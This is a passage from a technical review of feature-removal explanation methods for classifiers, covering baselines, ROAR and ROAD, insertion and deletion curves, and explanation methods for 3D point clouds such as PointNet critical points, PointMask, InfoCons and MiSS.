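for each feature. There are exceptions, such as text, where a tester can simply cut words, and 3D scans, where some classifiers accept any number of points. *Explaining by Removing* describes 26 explanation methods as ways of simulating removal. The removal operator is the first of three choices that distinguish them. The other two are which behaviour of the classifier to examine and how to summarise each feature's influence on it.

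### Constants, blur and noise

The simplest way to remove features is to replace them with a fixed baseline, such as zero or the average over the data set. This only shows what the classifier would return if the features had exactly those values, which can mislead in two ways. A feature that already equals the baseline can't appear to matter, because replacing it changes nothing. The baseline can also act as evidence. For example, a classifier might treat a stretch of zeros in a heart trace as a pause between beats.

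For text, the usual baseline is a special mask word. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, consider it a natural choice for language models whose initial training used it to hide words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an example in which it fails. The language model BERT is trained further to label single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word in an input leaves just the mask word, which never occurs in this second set of training data. The output for it therefore depends largely on factors such as the network's random starting values, yet every explanation of this classifier uses that output.

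Replacing a region with a blurred copy of itself tests whether the classifier needs fine detail. This tends to understate the region's importance, because the blurred copy still shows its colours and rough shape. Noise hides more, but it adds a texture that few real images have, and the classifier may respond to that texture.

### Values from other inputs, or values that fit the rest

Removed features can also be filled in with values from real data. Independent filling takes these values at random from other inputs, ignoring the features that remain. Conditional filling takes only values that are plausible given the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only if the features are independent.

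Suppose two electrodes each register a wide spike in 20% of heartbeats. When one registers it, the other does too 90% of the time. A classifier reads only the first electrode, and gives "premature" a probability of 0.9 if that electrode registers the spike and 0.1 if it doesn't. In the beat to be explained, both electrodes register the spike. The table shows the average probability of "premature" under three ways of filling in removed inputs, where zero means "no spike".

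| Readings kept | Zeros | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| First electrode only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second electrode only | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

When only the second electrode remains, independent filling gives the first electrode a spike 20% of the time, and the average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Conditional filling gives it a spike 90% of the time, for an average of 0.82. The second electrode is therefore useless under independent filling and nearly sufficient under conditional filling, although the classifier never reads it.

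Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Independent filling shows which readings the classifier uses, while conditional filling shows how well someone could predict the output from the remaining readings alone. An engineer looking for the cause of a false alarm needs independent filling, and conditional filling could lead them to check the wrong electrode. The output term of the bottleneck objective corresponds to conditional filling, because p(y|z) is an average over all inputs that look the same after masking.

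However, independent filling creates combinations that may never occur. Suppose the electrodes always agree on real beats, and a second classifier returns 0.9 only if both register the spike. It gives the same output as the first classifier on every real beat. Removing the second electrode under independent filling lowers the second classifier's output to 0.26 and leaves the first classifier's at 0.90. Conditional filling gives 0.90 for both. The classifiers do differ, but only on beats where the electrodes disagree, which no patient will have.

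Under the logicians' strict definition, a subset is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values replace the other inputs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur use a milder version, which considers only values within a chosen distance of the original. Requiring the prediction to hold for every allowed value suits safety-critical systems, but one very unusual combination that changes the prediction is enough to disqualify a subset.

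### Inputs unlike the training data

The classifier's output may change because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data, whether or not the removed features mattered. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of what a network needs to recognise the classes, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

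A second experiment used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. The original model's accuracy soon fell, which made this order look like a good explanation. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, and began removing the informative ones.

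Hase and colleagues think that this objection needs a better argument. They point out that for one fixed classifier, the tester knows what changed the output, because the tester changed only the removed features. Training on the altered inputs would make them familiar, but it would also produce a different classifier. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from data, while its outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend partly on the random seed and on design choices. This objection is harder to answer because it applies even when the deletion test measures exactly what it is meant to measure.

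### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It uses the explanation method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch for each setting. Lower accuracy means a better ranking. On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better.

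ROAR tests whether some network can learn the classes from the remaining pixels. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, the result reveals more about the key features of the data set than about one trained classifier. Suppose two features are exact copies and the classifier uses only the first. The correct explanation is the first feature, but a new network trained without it learns to use the second. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing at many removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. That would reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original classifier used.

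ROAR may also test something other than individual explanations. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applies it to brain recordings using relevance maps averaged over groups of participants, so the result applies to the average map, not to the explanation of any one recording.

Retraining creates a further problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed: the new network can learn from the shape of the hole. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the filled image, they split the information that the new network can use into three parts:

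I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The first part comes from the remaining pixels and is what ROAR should measure. The second comes from the mask, and the third cancels it to the extent that the filling hides the mask. In their example, the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a good explanation removes the object. If both sides are equally common, the mask alone carries 1 bit about the class. With a conspicuous filling the third part is zero, so the new network can be right every time by looking for the hole, and the good explanation gets the worst possible score. If the filling blends in perfectly, the third part is also 1 bit and the total is zero, as it should be. (A predictor that learns alongside a selector can pick up the class from the mask in a similar way.)

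Rong and colleagues therefore propose ROAD, "remove and debias", which estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours with a linear rule and adds some noise. They found that this filling let them skip retraining with little change in the results, which cut computation by up to 99%. The ranking of methods also depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD alongside the usual removal tests because the shape of the removed region can leak information.

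ROAD doesn't remove another bias, however. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred explanation maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. The reason seems to be that blurred maps remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels. When pixels were removed from photographs of birds without using a classifier to choose them, removing a random half left retrained networks 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them 28% accurate.

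The bias affects bottleneck methods too. Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on small colour photographs and found that Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps from a late layer of the network, did slightly better than IBA and InputIBA. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, the difference disappeared.

### Generated fillings and rate-distortion explanations

Filling the gap with generated values is meant to keep the altered input close to real data without retraining the classifier. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, build this into an objective named after the theory of lossy compression. For each input x, they search for a soft mask s that minimises

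E[d(Φ(x), Φ(s × x + (1 − s) × v))] + λ Σ s.

Φ is the classifier, d measures how far apart two outputs are, and E averages over random fillings v. The first term is the distortion, and the second penalizes the size of the mask. The trade-off resembles that of the bottleneck, but it applies to a single input, and λ is the penalty per feature rather than per bit. The filling can be a constant, noise, a blurred copy or the output of an inpainting network, which is trained to fill gaps with plausible content. Kolek and colleagues consider only inpainting to stay within the distribution of real data.

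Their framework also allows features other than pixels or readings. For instance, a sound recording can be described by the strength and phase of each frequency, and removing a feature then means replacing one of those numbers.

The quality of a generated filling depends on the generator, which has to learn how the missing part depends on the rest. Kolek and colleagues call this a non-trivial task, and DoRaR's results suggest that a generator can do it badly, since accuracy on its rebuilt colour photographs fell to about 50% after the loss of 64 pixels. Even a perfect generator could hide the importance of the removed part, because it would give conditional filling. If a photograph still shows a dog's body, the generator will paint the head back in, so removing the head will hardly affect the prediction "dog", even if the classifier uses only the head.

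### Training the classifier on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier on altered inputs as well as intact ones. They add a second copy of each training text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, with the same label. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six data sets, and the classifiers became much more robust to missing words.

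This works for someone who is still building a classifier. If the classifier is already in use, the method explains a different classifier in its place, which may rely on different words. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add that random masks may hide the decisive features while the classifier is still trained to predict the right label, which could harm it. In their method, the classifier outputs a subset with each prediction. The loss penalizes the subset's size and any change of class when only that subset remains. Someone still has to choose what replaces the removed inputs, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur offer three options: a baseline, random draws and worst-case values.

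### How a search exploits the filling

Altered inputs that are unfamiliar to the classifier are a bigger problem when a method searches for the best mask than when it tests a ranking made another way. A search tries many altered inputs and keeps the one that scores best, so it tends to find inputs where the classifier responds to the values that replaced the removed parts.

A hypothetical classifier labels a heartbeat "premature" if any two neighbouring readings differ by more than 0.4 millivolts. In one premature beat, the background is a steady 0.5 millivolts and the QRS complex jumps to 1.5. If zeros replace the removed readings, keeping one background reading leaves 0.5 next to 0, so the classifier still returns "premature". A search for the smallest sufficient subset can therefore return any single reading, including one far from the QRS complex. If 0.5 replaces the removed readings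 instead, keeping one background reading gives a flat trace, and only a reading from the QRS complex preserves the class.

Real networks have less obvious weaknesses of this kind. Kolek and colleagues attribute them to regions of the input space where training never shaped the network's behavior, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn that searching for the smallest subset can make the problem worse. In image recognition, for example, Fong and Vedaldi's search added swirls to the rim of a cup.

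Hase and colleagues also searched for high-scoring subsets, but they used classifiers trained on masked texts, which should leave the search less to exploit. They gave every method the same computing budget. Their own search procedure outperformed methods including LIME and Integrated Gradients, and it was the only one that consistently beat random search.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Tests of a whole ranking usually use two curves. The insertion curve plots the probability of the original class after each step as features are restored, most important first, to an input with every feature removed. The deletion curve plots the same probability as features are removed from the full input, again most important first. The area under each curve is the average of the plotted probabilities. A good ranking should have a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

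The made-up three-feature classifier from the first section shows that the two can disagree. It returns 0.9 if features 1 and 2 are both present, 0.6 if at least one of them is missing but feature 3 is present, and 0.1 otherwise.

| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

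Insertion favours the ranking that starts with feature 3, because that is the best single feature to keep. Deletion favours the ranking 1, 3, 2, because removing features 1 and 3 eliminates both ways of reaching the class.

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHAPE, a method designed as an attack on these curves. SHAPE hides random parts of an image 6,000 times and scores each pixel by the average change in the output when that pixel is hidden. RISE, an older method, scores each pixel by the output when that pixel is visible.

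| Method | ResNet-50, insertion / deletion | ResNet-101, insertion / deletion | VGG-16, insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.684 / 0.223 | 0.687 / 0.174 | 0.614 / 0.118 |
| RISE | 0.769 / 0.091 | 0.788 / 0.150 | 0.755 / 0.099 |
| SHAPE | 0.771 / 0.104 | 0.844 / 0.088 | 0.731 / 0.101 |

SHAPE beat Grad-CAM on both curves for all three networks and scored about the same as RISE for two of the networks. Yet most of its maps are blotches spread over the picture, and Chowdhury and colleagues consider them almost entirely incomprehensible. They conclude that the curves can't replace human judgement.

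Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that good curves don't guarantee a usable explanation. It doesn't show that SHAPE's maps are wrong about the networks. They judged the maps by eye, without a user study, and a map that people can't read may still describe the classifier correctly, since a faithful map will look scattered if the network uses scattered bits of background.

Møller and colleagues instead train on the insertion curve itself. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a network to score every pixel. Each training step adds Gumbel noise to the scores, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and rewards the network if the unchanged classifier still returns its original class. Because k varies at random, the average reward approximates the area under the insertion curve. Adding the noise once and taking the top k also yields k different pixels, which L2X's repeated draws don't guarantee.

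Møller and colleagues score methods by the insertion area minus the deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four image classifiers. IBA averaged 0.455 over the three on which they ran it, and RISE averaged 0.422 over all four. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it scored 0.139 lower than RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM, once trained, only predicts each explanation, whereas most of the other methods optimise it directly on the classifier's output.

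The choice of filling affects these scores too. On the ConvNeXt network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur, while RISE scored 0.267, 0.266 and 0.198. The order of the methods stayed the same, but Ra-NEM's lead shrank from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Ra-NEM was also trained on these three kinds of filling.

In Møller and colleagues' formula, the deletion curve removes the least important features first. If both curves fill in removed features the same way, it is the insertion curve read backwards, so it doesn't test whether removing the most important features changes the output. A separate measure does test this, by finding how much of the input must be set to zero, in a method's order of importance, before the class changes. On ResNet-50, the average was 16.8% in Ra-NEM's order and 24.2% in RISE's.

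A high score on these curves shows that the classifier's output responds quickly to the features in this order when the removed features are filled in this way. That response may reflect how the classifier handles zeros or blur, and the score doesn't show whether another ranking would have done as well. For a method trained on the curve, a high score mainly shows that the training succeeded.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

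With text, a tester can sometimes remove part of the input and still have an ordinary input. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. A question without its hint is still a normal question, so nothing has to replace the hint. The researchers recorded how the language model Qwen3-8B's answers changed when the hint was missing, then trained models to predict the result, including the new answer.

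A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome exactly in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model with the same kind of training, did so in 58.1% of cases for the same target, and Qwen3-8B without the training in only 8.9%. The untrained model predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. The test covers one kind of hint, whose effect can easily be determined with certainty by running the model again without it. Li and colleagues recommend checking such predictions against direct experiments where the stakes are high.

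## How are the decisive points of a lidar or other 3D scan found?

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to locate each spot they hit. The result is a point cloud, an unordered set of 3D coordinates. Depth cameras produce similar data. Self-driving cars use networks to recognise objects in such clouds, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a post may not brake. An engineer investigating the mistake will want to know which points led to it.

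If a classifier accepts any number of points, a tester can actually delete some of them, but this also makes the cloud sparser. If the deleted points lie close together, the object loses a part.

Most of the experiments use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed models of objects in 40 categories, with 2,468 reserved for testing. Each point cloud is sampled from the surface of a model and often has 1,024 points. These clouds are much cleaner than a lidar scan, which shows only the side of an object that faces the sensor.

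### The points that survive PointNet's pooling

*PointNet* (2016) introduced a network that learns directly from raw coordinates. It passes each point separately through the same small network, which turns the three coordinates into 1,024 output values, called features. Max-pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature over all the points, and the rest of the network receives only these 1,024 maxima. The maxima don't depend on the order of the points, so neither does the network's output.

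A point that supplies at least one maximum is a critical point. In this made-up cloud of four points and three features, A, B and D are critical:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |

Deleting C leaves all three maxima unchanged, so the output stays exactly the same. The critical points are therefore a sufficient subset under real deletion, with no trained selector and no filling. *PointNet* also describes an upper-bound shape, made up of all the points that could be added without changing any maximum. Any cloud that contains the critical points and stays within this shape gets the same classification. (PointNet also has a module that first rotates the cloud, and the guarantee requires that this rotation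 stay the same.)

This subset has two weaknesses as an explanation. It can be much larger than necessary, because it preserves all 1,024 maxima, far more than are needed to preserve one class. It is also the same whichever class the user asks about, because the method doesn't use the layers after the pooling step.

Removing critical points may also have little effect. If A and B are removed, C supplies the maxima instead, and they become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, close to the original values. *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2023) describes this as influence being redistributed among the remaining points. It scores each point by how many maxima the point supplies, a method *InfoCons* calls Critical Points++, but uses the scores to delete the most influential points. Stray points from a faulty sensor tend to supply many maxima, so deleting them brings the network closer to the conditions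 it was trained under.

The abstract of *Do Point Cloud Models Learn Object Contour Features?* says that networks built like PointNet learn the contours of objects in their intermediate layers, and presents this as evidence against the view that they base their decisions on critical points. The two claims are compatible, because the features may well measure contours, but max-pooling guarantees that only critical points affect the later layers, whatever the features measure.

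### Saliency from deleting points

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, define a point's contribution as the increase in the classifier's loss when the point is missing. Deletion has no gradient, so they approximate it by moving the point towards the centre of the cloud. Points at the centre carry little information about an object's shape, so moving a point there has roughly the same effect as deleting it.

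To check this, they deleted 100 of 1,024 points from thousands of clouds and, in a copy of each cloud, moved the same 100 points to the centre. PointNet gave both versions the same class in more than 95% of cases. The saliency score is

s = −(∂L/∂r) r²,

where L is the loss and r is the point's distance from the centre. It is positive if moving the point inwards would raise the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the points. After deleting the five highest-scoring points, the method recalculates the scores, because a point that was a mere backup may now matter.

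The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 after up to 200 of the 1,024 points were deleted. The ranges for random deletion cover every number of deleted points up to 200.

| Points deleted | PointNet (%) | PointNet++ (%) | DGCNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87–89 | 88–90 | 89–91 |
| Those supplying the most maxima | 58.1 | – | – |
| Those with the highest saliency | 44.3 | 58.5 | 64.2 |

PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly to small neighbourhoods, and DGCNN combines each point's features with those of its neighbours, so the critical-point argument doesn't directly apply to either. The saliency score needs only a gradient, so it works for all three.

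Random deletion controls for density but not for damage to the shape. PointNet still classified over 80% of the objects correctly when 600 of the 1,024 points were missing at random, so lower density doesn't explain its errors when salient points are deleted. But the salient points form clusters, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues observe that people also mistake some of the damaged objects for something else. If a lamp without its base looks like another object, a new prediction may be correct. Deleting a randomly chosen compact patch of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

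Removing the points that the method scored as most salient for PointNet also made the clouds much harder for PointNet++ and DGCNN to classify. So the scores partly identify what makes an object recognisable to other networks too.

Deleting the points with the lowest scores raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%, which the paper likens to removing noise. However, the score is computed from the loss for the correct label, so deleting these points removes evidence against the correct answer and naturally raises accuracy. A car on the road couldn't do this because it doesn't have the label. Because the score depends on the correct label, it also explains a misclassified cloud by the points that support the correct class, not the points that led to the error.

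### Potential influence and actual influence

Max-pooling also limits how well gradients can rank points. Levi and Gilboa (2024) prove in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* that every point outside PointNet's critical set has a gradient of zero. The critical set has at most one point per feature, so with 2,048 points and 1,024 features, at least half of the points get the same score and their order is arbitrary.

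Levi and Gilboa's own method, FBI (feature-based interpretability), scores a point by adding up the absolute values of its features before the pooling. In the "Sum" column of the small example, C has the highest score, 1.6, although deleting C alone has no effect. They accept this because they want to measure a point's potential to contribute rather than its actual contribution.

They tested the scores by deleting from 10% to 90% of the points, highest-scoring first, and averaging the classifier's accuracy over these steps. A lower average is better.

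| Method | PointNet | GDANet | RPC | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.65 | 59.43 | 66.12 | 55.60 |
| Critical points | 64.08 | 57.85 | 61.93 | 51.66 |
| Gradients | 61.95 | 54.43 | 59.71 | 50.64 |
| LIME, better setting | 50.68 | 43.52 | 47.22 | 34.80 |
| FBI | 39.20 | 40.00 | 43.57 | 41.05 |

FBI did best on three of the four networks. It took 0.003 milliseconds, compared with 50 seconds for LIME in the better setting, because it only adds up numbers the network has already computed.

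The critical points barely beat a random order, even on PointNet, where they are exactly sufficient. The small example shows how this can happen. Deleting the critical points A and B leaves maxima of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Deleting the two points with the highest sums, C and B, leaves 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, so the second feature almost disappears. FBI does well because it deletes the backups along with the points they would replace. A good result in this test therefore shows that a ranking finds groups of interchangeable points, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked point had any effect on the original output.

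### PointMask: a bottleneck with a fixed prior

Asgari Taghanaki, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *PointMask*, applied the information bottleneck to point clouds five years before *InfoCons*. PointMask is a layer in front of PointNet that trains together with it, so it doesn't explain a finished classifier. For each point, a network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution and draws a number J from it. The mask value is

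m = max(0, sigmoid(J) − t),

where the sigmoid squeezes J into the range from 0 to 1 and t is a threshold. The layer multiplies the point's coordinates by m. A masked point therefore moves to the origin instead of disappearing. Kept points move as well. At t = 0.5, the value used in the published code, m can't exceed 0.5, so every kept point ends up at least halfway to the origin. PointNet sees a distorted object, not a selection of its original points.

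The prior for J is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because this prior is the same for every cloud, the KL penalty is an upper bound on the information that J carries about the cloud, but the penalty doesn't count the information in the coordinates of the points that are kept. A selector that follows the prior exactly has zero penalty, and it keeps half of the points at a threshold of t = 0.5 and about 20% at t = 0.7. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that higher thresholds left only the key parts of an object. This is at least partly because a higher threshold keeps fewer points under the same prior.

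In their most instructive experiment, which used no explanation method, they added a letter-shaped pattern of points to every training object in ModelNet10, a smaller version of ModelNet40. Each class had a different letter. PointNet classified nearly all test objects correctly when they had the pattern. Without it, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, even when the pattern used in training was a single point.

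Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues conclude that PointNet relied on the one planted point and ignored the other 2,048. Their result shows only that removing the point changes the predictions. To show that the point is also sufficient, they would have needed to give the network the point without the object. Still, planted points are useful because the right explanation is known, which is rare in this field. A list of critical points would presumably include the planted one, but among hundreds of others.

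Masking a random share of the points during training made the network less dependent on weak patterns. With 256 planted points, accuracy on clean objects was 42% after random masking and 76% with PointMask. On randomly rotated objects from ModelNet40, PointMask raised accuracy from 76.9% to 82.2%, but PointNet without PointMask reached 81.1% once dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, was removed.

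### What InfoCons asks of a subset

*InfoCons* explains a trained classifier by looking for a critical subset of points that should be both faithful and conceptually coherent. It defines a faithful subset as one that preserves the points that causally influence the prediction. A conceptually coherent subset forms a structure that people recognise as meaningful, such as the wing of an aircraft.

PointNet's critical points are not very coherent. Zheng and colleagues describe them as spread evenly along the object's skeleton, and Levi and Gilboa say the selection looks nearly random in places. An engineer can do little with a few hundred scattered dots. But a faithful explanation can be incoherent if the classifier relies on something incoherent. For the network with the planted point, the faithful explanation is one dot in empty space, and a method that favours recognisable parts might highlight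 the object's legs instead. An explanation can be both faithful and coherent only if the classifier recognises objects by roughly the parts that people do.

The method works in three steps:

1. A selective function, learned from data, gives every point a critical score. Together the scores form a map of the cloud.
2. Training raises the information that the selected part carries about the classifier's decision, and a prior limits the information it carries about the input.
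3. The scores divide the cloud into concepts, which are groups of points with differing influence on the prediction.

The third step gives the user more than one subset. In a scan of a chair, for instance, the legs might form the most influential concept, followed by the back and then the seat. An engineer could then remove each in turn to see how the prediction changes.

The loss has the usual bottleneck form, a prediction term plus β times a KL penalty. Gradient descent adjusts the selective function to lower this loss, while the classifier stays fixed. The prediction term depends only on how well the selected points preserve the classifier's prediction, so the selection can be a single chair leg if that leg is enough for the class "chair".

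The loss has no term for coherence. A score map may still be smooth, for example because neighbouring points have similar features and the selective function gives similar inputs similar scores. This smoothness comes from the networks and would appear even if the classifier depended on only one point in a neighbourhood.

### What the learned prior in InfoCons may depend on

PointMask's prior is the same for every cloud, but the prior in InfoCons comes from the data. It is a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the features the network computes from the points. *InfoCons* calls the prior unbiased, but doesn't state whether the mean and variance come from one cloud, a training batch or the whole data set. This choice determines what the penalty measures, by the identity for priors that depend on part of the input.

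Suppose half of the clouds are vans and half are trees. One feature equals +1 at every point of a van and −1 at every point of a tree, and the bottleneck adds noise of variance 0.25 to it. The noisy feature still reveals the class almost perfectly, so it carries nearly ln 2 (0.69) nats of information about the class.

| Mean and variance taken from | Prior for a van | Charge per point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
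| The whole data set | Mean 0, variance 1.25 | 0.80 |
| The van's own cloud | Mean 1, variance 0.25 | 0 |

When the prior comes from the whole data set, the penalty is an upper bound on the information about the cloud, and it exceeds 0.69 because a normal distribution fits two separate values poorly. When the prior comes from the cloud itself, the penalty bounds only the information beyond the cloud's own mean and variance, so the feature that reveals the class passes through at every point without adding to the penalty. A prior from a batch lies between the two. In a batch of 32, each cloud supplies only 1/32 of the data for its own prior, so the penalty would be close to the one for the whole data set, apart from random variation between batches.

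With a prior computed from the cloud itself, the penalty falls on points whose features differ from the rest of the object, so it measures what they add to a general impression of the cloud. This is reasonable if the engineer also has that impression. But a point with zero penalty might still be essential to the prediction, and *InfoCons* couldn't use the penalty to claim that its subsets contain little information about the input. The word "unbiased" doesn't resolve this, because even a perfectly accurate estimate of one cloud's mean would make the prior depend on that cloud.

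### The evidence for InfoCons

The quantitative tests in *InfoCons* use ModelNet40 and cover eight classifiers of three types: networks that process points individually, like PointNet; networks that build up from small neighbourhoods to larger ones, like PointNet++; and networks based on self-attention, in which each point's features depend on those of all the others. This range matters because the exact guarantee for critical points holds only for the first type.

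Deletion tests on these shapes measure faithfulness. They have the same problem as the earlier tests. Removing a coherent part changes the object, so a method that selects whole parts may do more damage per point than one that selects scattered points, even if the classifier relies on both equally. The method's advantage in these tests could therefore come from coherence, which makes it hard to treat faithfulness and coherence as separate successes.

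The evidence for coherence is mainly pictures of point clouds coloured by score. A reader can see whether the highlighted points form a wing or a handle, but this doesn't show that the classifier used that part as a unit. *XSPLAIN* (2026) gives more weight to human judgement, with a user study as well as comparisons with LIME and PointSHAP. Its classifier works on objects made of small soft blobs, known as Gaussian splats, and explains predictions through learned prototypes. Because the explanation is part of the classifier's design, the method can't replace InfoCons for a network already in use.

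*InfoCons* uses real scans from ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned everyday objects, and KITTI, a set of outdoor driving scenes, and presents them as a demonstration that the method scales to harder data. One KITTI example concerns a missing car in a single scan. An engineer would want this kind of failure explained, but one scan can't show how often the explanation would be right. There is therefore far less evidence for InfoCons in driving than for its use on computer-designed chairs and aircraft.

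The paper also puts the critical scores to work in two existing methods:

- SageMix creates additional training examples by blending two clouds, with saliency scores to decide which regions to keep.
- SIAdv creates clouds that fool a classifier by moving the points to which it is most sensitive.

*InfoCons* reports that its scores improved both. The attack result bears more directly on faithfulness, since an attack succeeds only if the chosen points affect the output. But the attack moves points only slightly, and a classifier can be very sensitive to a point's position even if removing the point would not change its prediction. Better training examples show that the scores are useful, but the scores could be useful even if they described the objects better than they described the classifier.

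No independent test of InfoCons seems to have appeared by October 2026. Newer work on 3D explanations has compared itself with other methods.

### Testing regions instead of learning a score

*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) addresses coherence and sufficiency without a bottleneck. It first groups the cloud's points into regions by position and curvature, using 16 regions for ModelNet40 and 40 for ShapeNet, another collection of 3D shapes. An explanation is a set of whole regions, so it consists of connected surface patches. A set is sufficient if the classifier keeps its prediction with at least a chosen probability τ when random substitutes replace the other regions.

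Regions also make the search manageable. There are 14,892 candidate sets of at most six out of 16 regions, and about 760,000 of at most five out of 40. A logic solver uses earlier results to propose promising sets. The method then tests each set by querying the classifier on batches of altered clouds until a statistical bound places the probability above or below τ. If the bound is still inconclusive after the allowed number of queries, the method compares the observed share with τ.

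When a set of regions is insufficient, the method discards all its subsets without testing them. This saves much time, but it assumes that adding regions never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Kelly and Chockler found that image classifiers violate this assumption, and Xing and Lagniez offer no evidence that it holds for point cloud classifiers. Xing and Lagniez's guarantee that no smaller sufficient set exists depends on this assumption and on the search finishing within the time limit.

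They compared MiSS with four methods that produce if-then rules, after adapting those methods to work on regions. Precision is the share of altered point clouds for which the classifier's prediction stays the same.

| Data and classifier | MiSS (%) | Best of the four rule methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | 87.0 | 65.8 |
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| ShapeNet, PointMLP | 95.0 | 94.8 |
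| ShapeNet, PointNet | 97.2 | 96.1 |

The lead is large in only one of the four settings, and none of the four competing methods was designed for point clouds. An explanation took 20 to 39 seconds on average. Stopping at the first sufficient set gave nearly the same precision in 4 to 23 seconds.

Xing and Lagniez replace a region with a patch from one of 32 training clouds, scaled to the region's size and placed at its centre, with a small random shift and rotation. They decided against deleting the points because their classifiers expect a fixed number, and against setting them to zero because that would pile up points at the origin and leave holes. The altered cloud looks more natural, but much of the information that was meant to be removed stays in it. If patches from other objects replace the four legs of a chair, there are still four clumps of points where the legs were. A classifier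 may recognise the chair from their arrangement, and the method would attribute the prediction to whichever regions it kept. With 40 regions, the centres alone give a fair outline of the object, which may be one reason why every method scored above 93% on ShapeNet.

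## How are the decisive parts of heart, motion and other sensor recordings found?

Each feature of a recording is the value of one channel at one moment. In PAM, a data set for recognising physical activities, each recording has 600 moments and 17 channels, or 10,200 features. Unlike the points of a 3D scan, these features have a fixed order in time. Explanation methods can use that order, but it also creates problems.

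### Duplicates, meaningful zeros and evidence spread over time

Neighbouring readings are nearly duplicates. At 500 readings per second, a QRS complex that lasts a tenth of a second covers 50 readings, and the readings on either side of a missing one are enough to estimate it. Removing isolated readings therefore takes away little information, and many selections of readings from the same wave are about equally good.

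Zero is often a meaningful sensor reading. An accelerometer lying still registers gravity, so replacing its readings on all three axes with zeros gives the classifier a recording of free fall. A zero from a motion detector in a smart home means nobody moved.

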